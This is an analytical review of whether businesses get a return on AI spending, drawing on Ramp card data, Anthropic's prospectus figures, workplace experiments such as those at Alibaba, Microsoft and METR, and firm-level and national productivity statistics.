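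Kharazian describes the top 1% of spenders as largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Some of them build products on the labs' models, according to Huang and colleagues, so tokens are a raw material for them. Suppose a start-up with 20 employees spends $204,000 a month on tokens, or $10,200 per employee, to run a coding assistant that brings in $300,000 a month from customers. If the tokens only saved employees' time, they would have to save 68% of it to be worth their cost. But because the tokens go into a product the start-up sells, its revenue covers them and leaves $96,000 a month for other costs.

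The start-up can earn a return, however, even if its customers do not. If those customers are only trying out the assistant, the lab's steady revenue from the start-up depends on their experiments. If the start-up charges less than it pays for tokens, its investors are paying for part of those experiments.

*No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026. If businesses used AI evenly all week, Sunday's share would be about 14%. The 6.3% is close to Sunday's share of ordinary card transactions, and Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. This is some evidence against widespread waste like that of Meta's overnight agents, which could run just as well on a Sunday. It does not distinguish useful work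 from experiments, since people do both on weekdays.

Customer support is the main area of growth outside engineering. Its share of the classified spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian thinks companies may be introducing chatbots to answer customers. If so, many of these systems are only a few months old, and some are presumably still pilots.

### What buyers told SemiAnalysis

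Huang and colleagues interviewed business customers by phone, over the messaging service Slack and at a conference run by the data company Databricks. Most of the companies had a hard cap on AI use, and budgets ranged from $250 to tens of thousands of dollars a month per employee. A large pharmaceutical company allowed $500, while the software company Workday and the payments company Stripe allowed about $2,000.

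Most employees at many of these companies stayed well below their limit. Huang and colleagues cite Anthropic's documentation, which lists average spending on Claude Code as $150–$250 a month per developer. At $250, a company breaks even on a developer who costs $15,000 a month if the tool saves about 1.7% of their time, compared with 10% at Uber's cap of $1,500, before the other costs are counted.

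They concluded that the stories of waste were overblown. In their view, Meta and Uber overspent because of poor incentives and lax oversight, not because the companies lacked worthwhile uses for the tokens. They also estimated that Meta, with its enormous token bill, provided only 3–5% of Anthropic's revenue.

Their evidence supports the narrower point that few companies behaved like Meta. It is much weaker evidence about returns, because a company's cap does not show what its employees achieve under it. People at an AI conference are also likely to be enthusiasts. SemiAnalysis sells forecasts to investors, and one of them already looks too optimistic. In June, the firm expected both labs to keep adding revenue from model access at the same monthly pace. Anthropic's total revenue rose by $6.8 billion between the first and second quarters, but by only $5.4 billion between the second and third.

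### Whether customers keep buying

Ramp's November update gives no renewal rate. In an older analysis of Ramp's data from May 2024, the venture investor Tunguz found that some AI vendors were losing customers, and called a loss of 15–25% of accounts common at their prices. That was before coding agents, so it is a poor guide to 2026. The share of Ramp's businesses that pay for AI rose to 56.8% in October 2026, so more are starting to pay than stopping, but the figure doesn't show how many have stopped.

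Better evidence comes from the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October for its planned public share sale, and from the third-quarter results it added a week later. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that revenue was $17.0 billion in the three months to September, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the past year, including more than 1,900 that had brought in over $1 million and about 250 that had brought in over $10 million.

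Customers that paid Anthropic more than $100,000 provided $26.1 billion, or 74% of its revenue for the year, according to Sacra. About 10,000 of them paid less than $1 million each, so that group paid at most about $10 billion in total. The remaining 1,900 or so therefore paid at least $16 billion, nearly half of Anthropic's revenue.

Anthropic depends less on its largest customers than it did earlier in 2026. The top five provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of the year but 21% in the third quarter, which implies about 29% in the first half.

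The prospectus also gives a net revenue retention of about 900%. Companies usually calculate this by dividing what their customers from a year ago pay now by what those customers paid then, counting any who left as zero. On that definition, customers who together paid Anthropic $1 million a year ago now pay about $9 million.

Net revenue retention is an average over dollars, so it can hide many failures. Suppose ten companies each paid $100,000 last year. This year eight cancel, one still pays $100,000, and one pays $8.9 million. Net revenue retention is 900%, although 80% of the customers have left. The figure is therefore strong evidence about where the money goes but very weak evidence about "most companies". Testing Hock Tan's claim would require the share of *customers* who stayed.

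Much less is known about OpenAI's customers. If businesses still provide about 60% of its revenue, as Huang and colleagues estimated in June, they account for roughly $30 billion of the $50 billion in annualized revenue reported at the end of September. In October, 40.6% of businesses using Ramp paid OpenAI and 44.8% paid Anthropic. Since only 56.8% paid for any AI, at least 28.6%, or about half of those paying for AI, must have paid both. A company that moves its work from one lab to the other looks like a lost customer in the first lab's accounts, even if its AI use is growing.

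### How much revenue could come from pilots?

According to Deutscher, Hock Tan said a sizable portion of the labs' enterprise revenue came from pilot projects. If so, many customers should be spending small sums for a few months and then stopping, and little of this year's revenue should come from last year's customers.

Anthropic's figures mostly show the opposite. If its retention figure covers all customers and compares the same quarters as its revenue, last year's customers now pay nine times as much as they did then, while total revenue is about twelve times as high. Those customers would then account for roughly 73% of third-quarter revenue. The sums are also large for trials. An insurer that gives fifty claims handlers an AI assistant for three months would spend far less than $1 million on it.

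Anthropic's customers have committed to little future spending, however, as one would expect if they were experimenting. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, and that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. Sacra puts Anthropic's contracted but not yet earned revenue at $13.8 billion at the end of September, which is less than two and a half months of sales at the third quarter's rate. That amount had grown by 28% since June, while quarterly revenue grew by 47%.

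A company that pays for AI by use isn't necessarily running a trial. A bank could run its customer service on Claude every day for years without a long contract. But it could also leave quickly if it found the service wasn't worth the money, so the labs cannot treat this revenue as secure.

Customers also switch models quickly. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models six months old or less, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). Some of these customers are presumably testing each new model. Others will have been using Claude Code all along and moved to the latest version, which is not really a new pilot.

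Some of the revenue comes from outside pilots and ordinary business use. Anthropic estimated that 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $2 billion, came from customers who were breaking its rules. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that some outside experts attribute much of this to distillation, in which a developer queries a model a huge number of times to train another one. These buyers may be getting excellent value, but for different purposes than an insurer or a law firm would have.

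Pilots could still make up a "sizable portion" of revenue, since the phrase might mean a quarter. At Anthropic, that would require pilots to account for nearly all of newer customers' spending or much of older customers' spending. The second is possible, because a company that expands a coding agent trial from 50 engineers to 1,000 buys twenty times as much and raises Anthropic's retention figure before deciding whether to keep the tool. But the claim that AI spending is *largely* experimental fits these records badly, at least for the coding tools that dominate it.

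The labs could settle the matter by publishing, for the customers who started in each month, how many were still paying a year later and how much. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an interview from before the filing, the analyst Harrison Rolfes asked for similar information on how long Anthropic's contracts last and how many people consistently pay the same amount.

### Spending before and after the panel

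Some of the heaviest spenders had cut back shortly before Hock Tan spoke. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* shows that monthly spending per employee among the top 1% fell by 9.7% in August, to $7,205. Holidays may have contributed, since many engineers take time off in August, but Ramp's customers were also paying 41% less per million tokens than in March, and some had made cheaper models the default for their staff. The dip may also be partly an artefact of the data, since the top 1% is a small group and late transactions had raised Ramp's July figure from about $7,400 to about $8,000.

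In October the top 1% spent $10,200 per employee, 9% more than in September. Total AI spending on Ramp rose by 1.65% to a new peak, while the average price of a million tokens fell by 21% in a month. If all the spending had been on tokens, customers would have bought about 29% more of them. Customers were evidently not giving up on AI, though lower prices also make it easier to waste tokens.

The labs may gain little from this growth in use. In October, Ramp customers' spending on tokens rose 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. Sacra estimates much faster growth, with Anthropic's annualized revenue rising from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October, or about 7% a month. Anthropic left its October figure blank in the November filing. Ramp may miss some large buyers, because nearly half of Anthropic's first-half revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google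 and Microsoft. A company that buys Claude that way pays its cloud provider, and Ramp may see only a cloud bill.

Anthropic's growth had slowed well before the panel. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that quarterly revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million, but they explain only a small part of the slowdown, since growth without them would have been about 52%. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to stronger competition, customers' dislike of several Claude models and perhaps seasonal effects, and expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. Customers who switch to a competitor's model have not decided that AI is a waste of money. According to Sacra, the legal software company Spellbook moved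 much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic began competing with it.

October's figures cover less than three weeks after Hock Tan's remarks, so they cannot show whether buyers later came to agree with him. Figures for November and December will also need careful interpretation, because Ramp has seen AI spending dip at that time of year before.

### Why companies might keep paying without a return

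A company that buys more tokens every month probably expects them to be worth the money, but it may be wrong. It may also have reasons to buy them that are unrelated to its own return. A law firm might buy AI because its clients ask whether it uses AI, or because its rivals buy it. Managers who have to meet a target for AI use have a reason to keep the bill high. A start-up that has just raised money can spend heavily for a year or two before anyone insists on a profit.

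At very large companies, AI bills may be too small to draw scrutiny, since a finance chief looking for savings has many bigger bills to look at first. About half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, Fried reports, but in the third quarter less than 0.1% of those customers' total expenses went to Anthropic. For a company with quarterly expenses of $5 billion, 0.1% would be $5 million. Optimists see the small share as room for growth.

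Azhar concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that it has "satisfied customers". The company's revenue is better evidence of satisfaction now than it would have been in early 2026, when some employers were rewarding staff for using tokens. Since then, many companies have introduced caps and cheaper default models, yet they are still buying more. Frontier models accounted for 69.5% of spending on Ramp in October, up from 67.7% in September, although cheaper models were available for much of the work. These companies have presumably decided that the better models are worth paying for, even if nobody has measured how much money they bring in.

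The top 1% remain the hardest to judge, because so many of them are spending investors' money. Kharazian warns that these companies are very similar, so they could all cut back at once. If venture funding became scarce, they would have to pay for tokens from their own revenue, and the labs would soon find out how much of the labs' revenue came from spending that earned customers a return.

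## What controlled experiments find about AI at work

A company that has a good year after buying AI cannot tell how the year would have gone without it. A controlled experiment provides that comparison. Suppose an insurer randomly gives an AI assistant to half of its 200 claims handlers. Both halves will have roughly equal numbers of keen and skilled handlers, so if the half with the assistant settles 10% more claims, the assistant is the most likely reason. When employees choose whether to use AI, those who use it may already have been faster workers.

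Many companies won't assign a tool at random but do introduce it in some offices before others. Researchers can then compare how each office changed. If claims processed per handler rise by 8% in an office that has an AI assistant, and by 3% over the same months in an office that doesn't have it yet, the estimated effect is 5 percentage points. This assumes that both offices would have changed by the same amount without the assistant, which is doubtful if the company started with its most promising office.

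### Customer service

The best-known study of a staggered rollout is *Generative AI at Work*, which Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond first circulated in 2023 and published in 2025. Quartz reported that a business software company gave its customer support staff a tool that suggested replies during chats, which they were free to ignore. Productivity rose by 14% on average and by 34% among novices, according to the summary in *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026). The tool probably passed on the habits of the best workers, who had less to learn from it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a later experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, found signs that such help can disrupt the work of top performers.

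*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of an AI agent that answers customers itself, run with 647 Alibaba customer service workers in August 2024. Alibaba randomly chose 302 of them to supervise the agent on standard requests while answering all other customers themselves. The other 345 worked without it. Over 17 days, the agent shortened the average chat by 3.2%, or about 15 seconds. Customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem, but their ratings on the standard requests fell by 0.41 on a five-point scale.

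Standard requests made up about 6% of chats. The other 94% became 1.8% shorter and received slightly better ratings, apparently because workers switched between customers less often. So most of the time saved probably came from chats that the AI agent didn't handle.

Wang and colleagues also matched each of the agent's chats with a similar one that a person had handled from the start.

| How the agent's chat went | Share of its chats | Change in length | Change in rating |
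|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.86 |
| Worker chose to take over | 12.3% | +9.5% | −0.52 |
| Software called a worker because the problem was too hard | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change |
| Software called a worker because the customer was frustrated | 8.6% | +40.8% | −0.93 |

If all these chats would otherwise have been equally long, the takeovers used up more than half of the time the agent saved by finishing chats alone. A better agent would save more time, both by finishing more chats and by leaving fewer for workers to take over.

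Alibaba's financial gain is harder to determine. It paid its freelance workers per chat, including for the agent's chats, so shorter chats did not directly lower its wage bill. It gave the agent to all its workers the day after the trial ended, which left little time for the full results to influence the decision.

### Coding assistants and agents

Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company ran some of the first big experiments with coding assistants. They gave randomly chosen developers a tool that suggested the next lines of code. *The effects of generative AI on high-skilled work*, a 2024 working paper published in the journal Management Science in 2026, combined the results for 4,867 developers. Those with the assistant completed 26% more tasks, though the true gain could have been from about 6% to 46%.

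Coding agents, which write and test whole changes, are newer. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026, as Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI spread through the company. Engineers who were using either agent in early January then merged 24% more pull requests than the researchers predicted they would have without it. The researchers based this prediction on the output of colleagues who never used the agents. The gain had not clearly faded by the end of April.

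Microsoft did not randomly choose who used the agents, so the early users may have had more suitable work that spring. Murphy-Hill and colleagues checked for this by analyzing the data as if the agents had arrived in October 2025. They found no gain from that date, which suggests that the early users were not already pulling ahead.

They also compared each engineer's own weeks and found that engineers merged 50% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on five or more days than in weeks without one. That figure is probably too high, since an engineer on holiday neither uses the agent nor merges code. Engineers merged 25% more in weeks with Copilot CLI than in weeks without an agent, and 11% more in weeks with Claude Code. This fits Microsoft's decision to move its engineers to Copilot CLI, but different divisions had access to the two tools. The three researchers acknowledge that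 they work for Microsoft, which owns the maker of Copilot CLI.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed the work through to finished software. They used records from 718 firms up to March 2026 to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. Agents raised the number of pull requests by 23%, close to the Microsoft figure. But the number of fixes and features the firms completed did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. Reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision, which is the bottleneck Demirer and colleagues found among GitHub users.

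AI agents could pay for themselves with a gain too small for Chen and Stratton to detect. For a developer who costs $15,000 a month, a 1.7% gain would cover $250 of tokens, and their data cannot distinguish a gain that small from zero. Covering $1,500, Uber's cap, would take a 10% gain, which is near the top of the range their results allow. Their figures average over everyone at a firm, including engineers who hardly used the agents, so heavy users may have gained more. Even so, the case for spending $1,500 a month is much weaker than the case for spending $250.

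### METR's developers, slower and then probably faster

In a 2025 experiment by METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities of AI systems, experienced developers of open-source software took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. The 16 developers listed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They had worked on their projects for five years on average and mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, according to *The effect of AI tools on coding*, a post on the blog Language Log. The developers had expected AI to speed them up, Fortune reported, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

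With so few developers, the slowdown could have been as small as 2% or as large as 39%. The trial is much stronger evidence that people misjudge their own speed. Waiting for a model to write code takes less effort than writing it, and people may well mistake less effort for less time. The 80% of AI users who told McKinsey that AI made them more productive could be making the same mistake.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. It published the results in February (METR 2026).

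| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten who returned, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later estimates point to a speed-up, but both ranges include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI.

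These choices leave the largest gains out of the measurement. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. With AI, five of them take two hours each and the other five take nine and a half. AI cuts the total from 100 hours to 57.5, a saving of 42.5%. If the developer submits only the second five, METR measures a saving of 5%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. The refusals suggest the same, because developers were turning down $50 an hour to work on tasks they chose themselves. But METR had paid $150 an hour in the first trial, which must explain some of the reluctance. Developers in early 2025 also liked working with AI even though it was slowing them down, so their refusal to work without it is better evidence that they enjoy using it than that it makes them faster.

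Agents also made task times harder to measure, because a developer who starts an agent on one task and works on another while it runs cannot easily say how long either took.

METR has since tried a design that gives nobody a reason to refuse, because every participant uses AI. In a pilot from November, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether a company should buy AI at all. It could help companies decide whether the newest model is worth its higher price, as many of Ramp's customers now must.

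### Speed and value

Even a correct measure of speed can exaggerate what AI is worth. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) distinguishes the gain on tasks people did before AI, the gain on tasks they take on because of it, and the gain in the value of their work. For example, an analyst using AI might make a set of charts in one hour that would take ten hours by hand, a tenfold speedup. But if the charts are worth only $100 to the company, nobody would have spent ten hours on them, and the company gains at most $100 rather than nine hours of the analyst's pay.

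People seem to be aware of this difference. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in the spring, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Respondents also thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the months when METR's trial found that experienced developers worked more slowly with AI. Both findings could be right, because the survey covered different people doing a wider range of jobs, but gains recalled from memory are a poor basis for deciding how much to spend on AI.

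### Office assistants and a quota of 200 questions

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of an office assistant. Over six months, half of 7,137 workers at companies in various industries had access to Microsoft 365 Copilot. Those who used it came to spend about two hours less a week on email, but the researchers found no change in the amount or kind of other work they did. Two hours is 5% of a 40-hour week, close to the Department for Work and Pensions' 4%. This saving would likewise easily cover the cost of a licence if employees did something useful with the time.

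AI can also make work faster but worse. *Faster, Higher, Stronger?* (Klier, 2026) reports an experiment in which 128 employees of a multinational industrial company did three kinds of task with or without generative AI. Those with AI were faster at all three. Their work was better when they had to package existing knowledge or create something new, but worse when they had to acquire knowledge, a decline that a company measuring only speed would have missed.

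The gains from AI also depend on who uses it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 1,174 adults worked on a business problem. AI helped everyone, but it helped less-educated people much more. Companies that give the most expensive tools to their most senior staff may therefore be giving them to the employees who gain least. At Microsoft, however, junior engineers and senior managers both gained more than mid-career engineers.

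*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the waste that Hock Tan described. The study covers a large Chinese medical-device company that gave about 5,000 employees access to an AI assistant in March 2025. Only 14.8% tried it in the first month, so the company required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month and threatened repeat offenders with a fine of about 2% of their monthly pay. Many more people then tried the assistant, but 12% of users submitted exactly 200 queries, activity surged before each monthly deadline, and 31% of all queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work.

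In July headquarters sent a memo halving the quota. Some branches applied the cut at once, some waited, and 15 kept the old quota until the end of the year, so the researchers could compare branches with and without the cut. The lower quota reduced queries by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries accounted for about 90% of the drop. Useful queries hardly changed. Among sales staff, monthly sales rose by 7%.

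The result on queries is convincing because Gong and colleagues could read every query. The result on sales is harder to believe in full. The average employee submitted 29 fewer queries a month, which at two minutes each frees about an hour, or well under 1% of working time. Sales trends in the two groups of branches had been similar beforehand, but branches that act promptly on a memo from headquarters may also be better run in other ways.

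Nobody learned anything from nearly a third of the queries at this company, and the quota was the cause. Headquarters could have seen this in its own records, but it changed the policy because employees complained, without reading their queries.

### From activity to revenue

Experiments on AI at work rarely measure financial results. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) collected 14 studies of software developers, ten of them randomised. Nine measured how long tasks took, four counted saved changes to code, and one counted lines of code. None of these outcomes is revenue or profit, and a company could improve on all three while losing money.

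In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) analysed seven randomised trials at a large international shopping platform in 2023 and 2024. A chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by 16.3% compared with showing customers only an automatic message that no service was available. AI that interpreted search queries or wrote product descriptions raised sales by about 2–3%. AI-written advertising had no detectable effect.

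The four uses that worked added about $5 a year in sales per consumer. If the platform kept 20% of that after paying for the goods, it would have $1 a year per consumer to cover tokens, software and engineers. Sales figures alone aren't enough to tell whether that would cover those costs. The platform did learn enough to continue, going from a handful of AI applications in 2023 to more than 60 in 2025. Two of the researchers had worked for the platform as consultants, and a third was an employee.

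*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports the experiment most relevant to Hock Tan's claim, a study of 515 fast-growing start-ups. According to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, all of them received AI credits, access to frontier models and technical training. A randomly chosen group also received case studies of how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship. Compared with the other companies, those given case studies found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks and earned 1.9 times as much revenue.

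Both groups had the tools, so the difference came from knowing where to use them. This supports Tan's view that many companies spend on AI without knowing where it pays. It also suggests that companies can learn this, in part from other companies' experiments, which costs less than spending tokens on their own.

The revenue figure is an average, and the largest gains went to the top tenth of companies. In a hypothetical example with 100 start-ups in each group, 90 earn $1,000 each, and the other ten earn $50,000 each without the case studies or $103,000 each with them. Average revenue is then 1.9 times as high in the group with the case studies, although they did nothing for 90% of its companies. "Most companies" could therefore see no return even when the average gain is large. The programme also lasted only ten weeks, and an established insurer cannot rearrange its work as easily as a start-up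 can.

### How quickly the results age

Alibaba tested its agent in August 2024, and AI had changed a great deal by the time Wang and colleagues reported the results in May 2026. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent did so on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

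The index measures the quality of the work rather than buyers' returns, but a change of this size can reverse a buyer's decision. Suppose a company pays freelancers $500 per project. It could let an agent try each project first, at a cost of $20 in tokens and $100 to check the result, and hire a freelancer whenever the agent fails. At a success rate of 2.5%, the average project would cost about $608, so using the agent would waste money. At 41.3%, it would cost about $414. The company would break even at 24%, so it would still lose a little money with Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, which each scored about 21% in Anthropic's results.

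Succeeding at separate projects is also easier than doing a whole job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation that published the test. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Findings about how people respond to incentives will probably hold true for longer than findings about particular tools, because a quota for AI use will encourage pointless queries whichever model employees use.

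### An experiment that could test Hock Tan's claim

In a direct test, researchers would recruit companies that were about to start buying AI, randomly assign half to begin at once and pay the others to wait a year. They would then compare operating profit after the cost of tokens, integration and checking. If profit margins typically move by 10 percentage points a year for other reasons, and AI adds one point, the trial would need about 1,600 companies in each group, by a standard calculation.

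That trial would still produce only an average, while Tan's claim is about most companies. Researchers would have to randomise teams within each company to count how many companies gain, so that each had its own comparison. The separate estimates would be rough and would miss any gain from reorganising the whole company. But Tan would be right if most of several hundred companies showed no gain over costs beyond what luck could explain. The companies could also label each token purchase as a trial or as regular use, which would show how much of the spending is experimental.

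Trials now under way address narrower questions. Cullen's registered trial, *Creating AI Coworkers*, runs at a large consulting firm until July 2027. It randomises whether employees get credit towards recognition and promotion for building AI agents from their own knowledge, so it will test how to encourage AI experimentation more than whether it is worth the money.

To find out whether companies learn from their experiments, the researchers would need a second year in which both groups received the same token budget and the same models. If the experienced companies had learned nothing from the first year's experiments, they would earn no more from that budget than the beginners.

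## What firm-level and national statistics show

If AI makes companies more productive, the gains should eventually appear in their accounts, and in national statistics once enough companies have become more productive. These records are useful for testing a claim about "most companies" because they cover thousands of firms that would not volunteer for a trial or speak at a conference. But they usually show only whether a firm uses AI, not how much it spent on it.

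### AI use and company accounts

A 2026 study of firms in the European Union and the United States found that adopting AI raised labour productivity by about 4%, according to *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of research on the subject. The study matched the European Investment Bank's survey of companies with their accounts for 2019 to 2024. Large firms made most of the gains. Because most firms are small, the typical firm probably gained much less than 4%.

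A 4% rise in labour productivity also differs from a 4% return because it doesn't subtract what firms spent to achieve it. The gain came through capital deepening, which means that firms gave each employee more equipment and software. If each employee adds $100,000 a year to the value of what a firm sells, a 4% gain is worth $4,000. The same gain leaves the firm $1,000 better off per employee if the extra equipment and software cost $3,000 a year for each one, and $1,000 worse off if they cost $5,000.

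*The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) also found that labour productivity rose with AI adoption in Europe between 2021 and 2025. The link was strongest for image recognition and process automation. A factory that uses cameras to spot faulty parts may not buy any tokens, so this result is weak evidence about the spending Hock Tan criticised. The paper's publisher, Eurochambres, represents chambers of commerce, many of which help their members adopt AI.

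Results for the biggest American companies are less favourable. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) compared revenue per employee at companies with different levels of AI adoption from 2016 to 2025, and those with the highest levels did not consistently earn more per employee. The paper suggests that the gains may not have arrived yet, or that companies with less productive staff may find AI more attractive. Revenue per employee is a crude measure, since a company can raise it by outsourcing work.

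The European results could overstate AI's benefits, because well-run firms may adopt AI sooner. None of these studies randomised who got AI or subtracted what the firms spent on it.

### Firm Data on AI

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They worked with central banks, which do not sell AI services. In the version revised in March, 69% of firms were using AI, but 89% of executives said AI had not affected their firm's labour productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the past three years. More than 90% reported no effect on employment.

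The 89% of firms that saw no effect seems to include firms that do not use AI and could hardly have seen one. If the figure covers the whole sample, at most 11% of firms saw any effect. Even if all of those were among the 69% that use AI, only about 16% of AI users saw an effect, which supports Hock Tan's claim that most companies cannot find a return.

But these executives could easily have missed a small gain. For the employee in the earlier examples, who costs $15,000 a month, a productivity gain of about 0.1% would cover what the median Ramp customer spends on AI per employee. Nobody could see a gain that small in sales per employee, which changes every year with prices, demand and hiring.

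*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 750 corporate executives, found that AI had raised labour productivity. Brent Meyer of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta worked on both surveys. Their results are compatible, since large gains at a few firms can raise the average even if most firms see no effect.

Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over the next three years and cut employment by 0.7%. American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25%. For an employee who costs $180,000 a year, that gain would be worth about $4,000 annually by the end of the period. The median Ramp customer spends far less than that on AI, at $200 per employee a year, but customers at the 90th percentile spend more than twice as much, at $9,600. If the forecast is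 right, AI will pay for itself at companies that spend modestly, but heavy spenders will need much larger gains than the average to break even.

### Danish pay records

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) combines surveys with tax records, which don't depend on what people notice and remember. The researchers surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations in which AI chatbots should be especially useful, such as accounting, software development and teaching. In the latest round, in late 2024, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces responded. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to monthly records of each worker's pay and hours, and the researchers compared how pay and hours changed for chatbot users and for similar workers who didn't use chatbots.

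Pay and hours changed by the same amount in both groups. The estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2% two years after the launch of ChatGPT, and the result was the same for people who used chatbots every day. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not change how many people they employed either.

In the study's 2025 version, users reported saving an average of 2.8% of their work time, or about an hour in a 37-hour week, according to TechRadar's *Generative AI isn't biting into wages, replacing workers, and isn't saving time*. Most users (85%) said they spent the saved time on other work tasks. At workplaces that encouraged chatbots and provided their own tools and training, 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day, though keen users may be more likely to work at such places.

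The study provides little evidence on whether employers earned a return. If a worker becomes 2.8% more productive and the employer passes on a third of the gain, pay rises by about 0.9%, which the study cannot rule out. If the employer keeps the whole gain, pay does not change and the employer's return is higher. Humlum and Vestergaard had firms' financial records only up to 2022, so they could not check sales or profits.

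They think Danish employers may be at the bottom of a productivity J-curve, in which companies pay for reorganisation before they benefit from it. They cite McElheran and colleagues (2025), who found such a dip among American manufacturers. But those data end in 2021, before ChatGPT, and cover AI used in production, so they are a poor guide to how deep or long a dip chatbots might cause at a law firm.

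*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a newer Danish study from the country's central bank, found that employment fell behind at firms that first used AI in 2023. It measured how far each firm's employment fell short of its previous path, then compared that shortfall with the one at firms that did not adopt AI. The adopters were 6% further behind after two years and 11% by late 2025. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired fewer people rather than laying anyone off. Wages did not change.

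If those firms produced as much as they would have with more staff, they saved a lot of money. At a 50-person firm, 11% is between five and six salaries. But a firm that is losing customers also stops hiring, and employment records alone cannot show whether a firm needed fewer workers because of AI or because it had less business. Firms that adopted AI early may also have been growing unusually fast, in which case some slowdown was likely even without AI. Sales data for the same firms would show whether they were getting the same work done with fewer people.

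### How many American businesses use AI

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share that had at 17–20% between December 2025 and May 2026. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* puts the latest figure at 24.6%, for the two weeks to 4 October.

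Other surveys produce much higher figures because they count different things. The Census working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weights each firm by its number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figures with surveys of workers and executives. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* breaks down the results of *Firm Data on AI* by country.

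| What the survey measured | Period | Share using AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses | November 2025 | 17.3% | Kent Applied |
| US businesses | September–October 2026 | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
| US businesses, weighted by employment | November 2025–January 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| US workers using generative AI for work | November 2025 | about 41% | Allen |
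| US firms, as reported by senior executives | November 2025–January 2026 | 78% | NBER |

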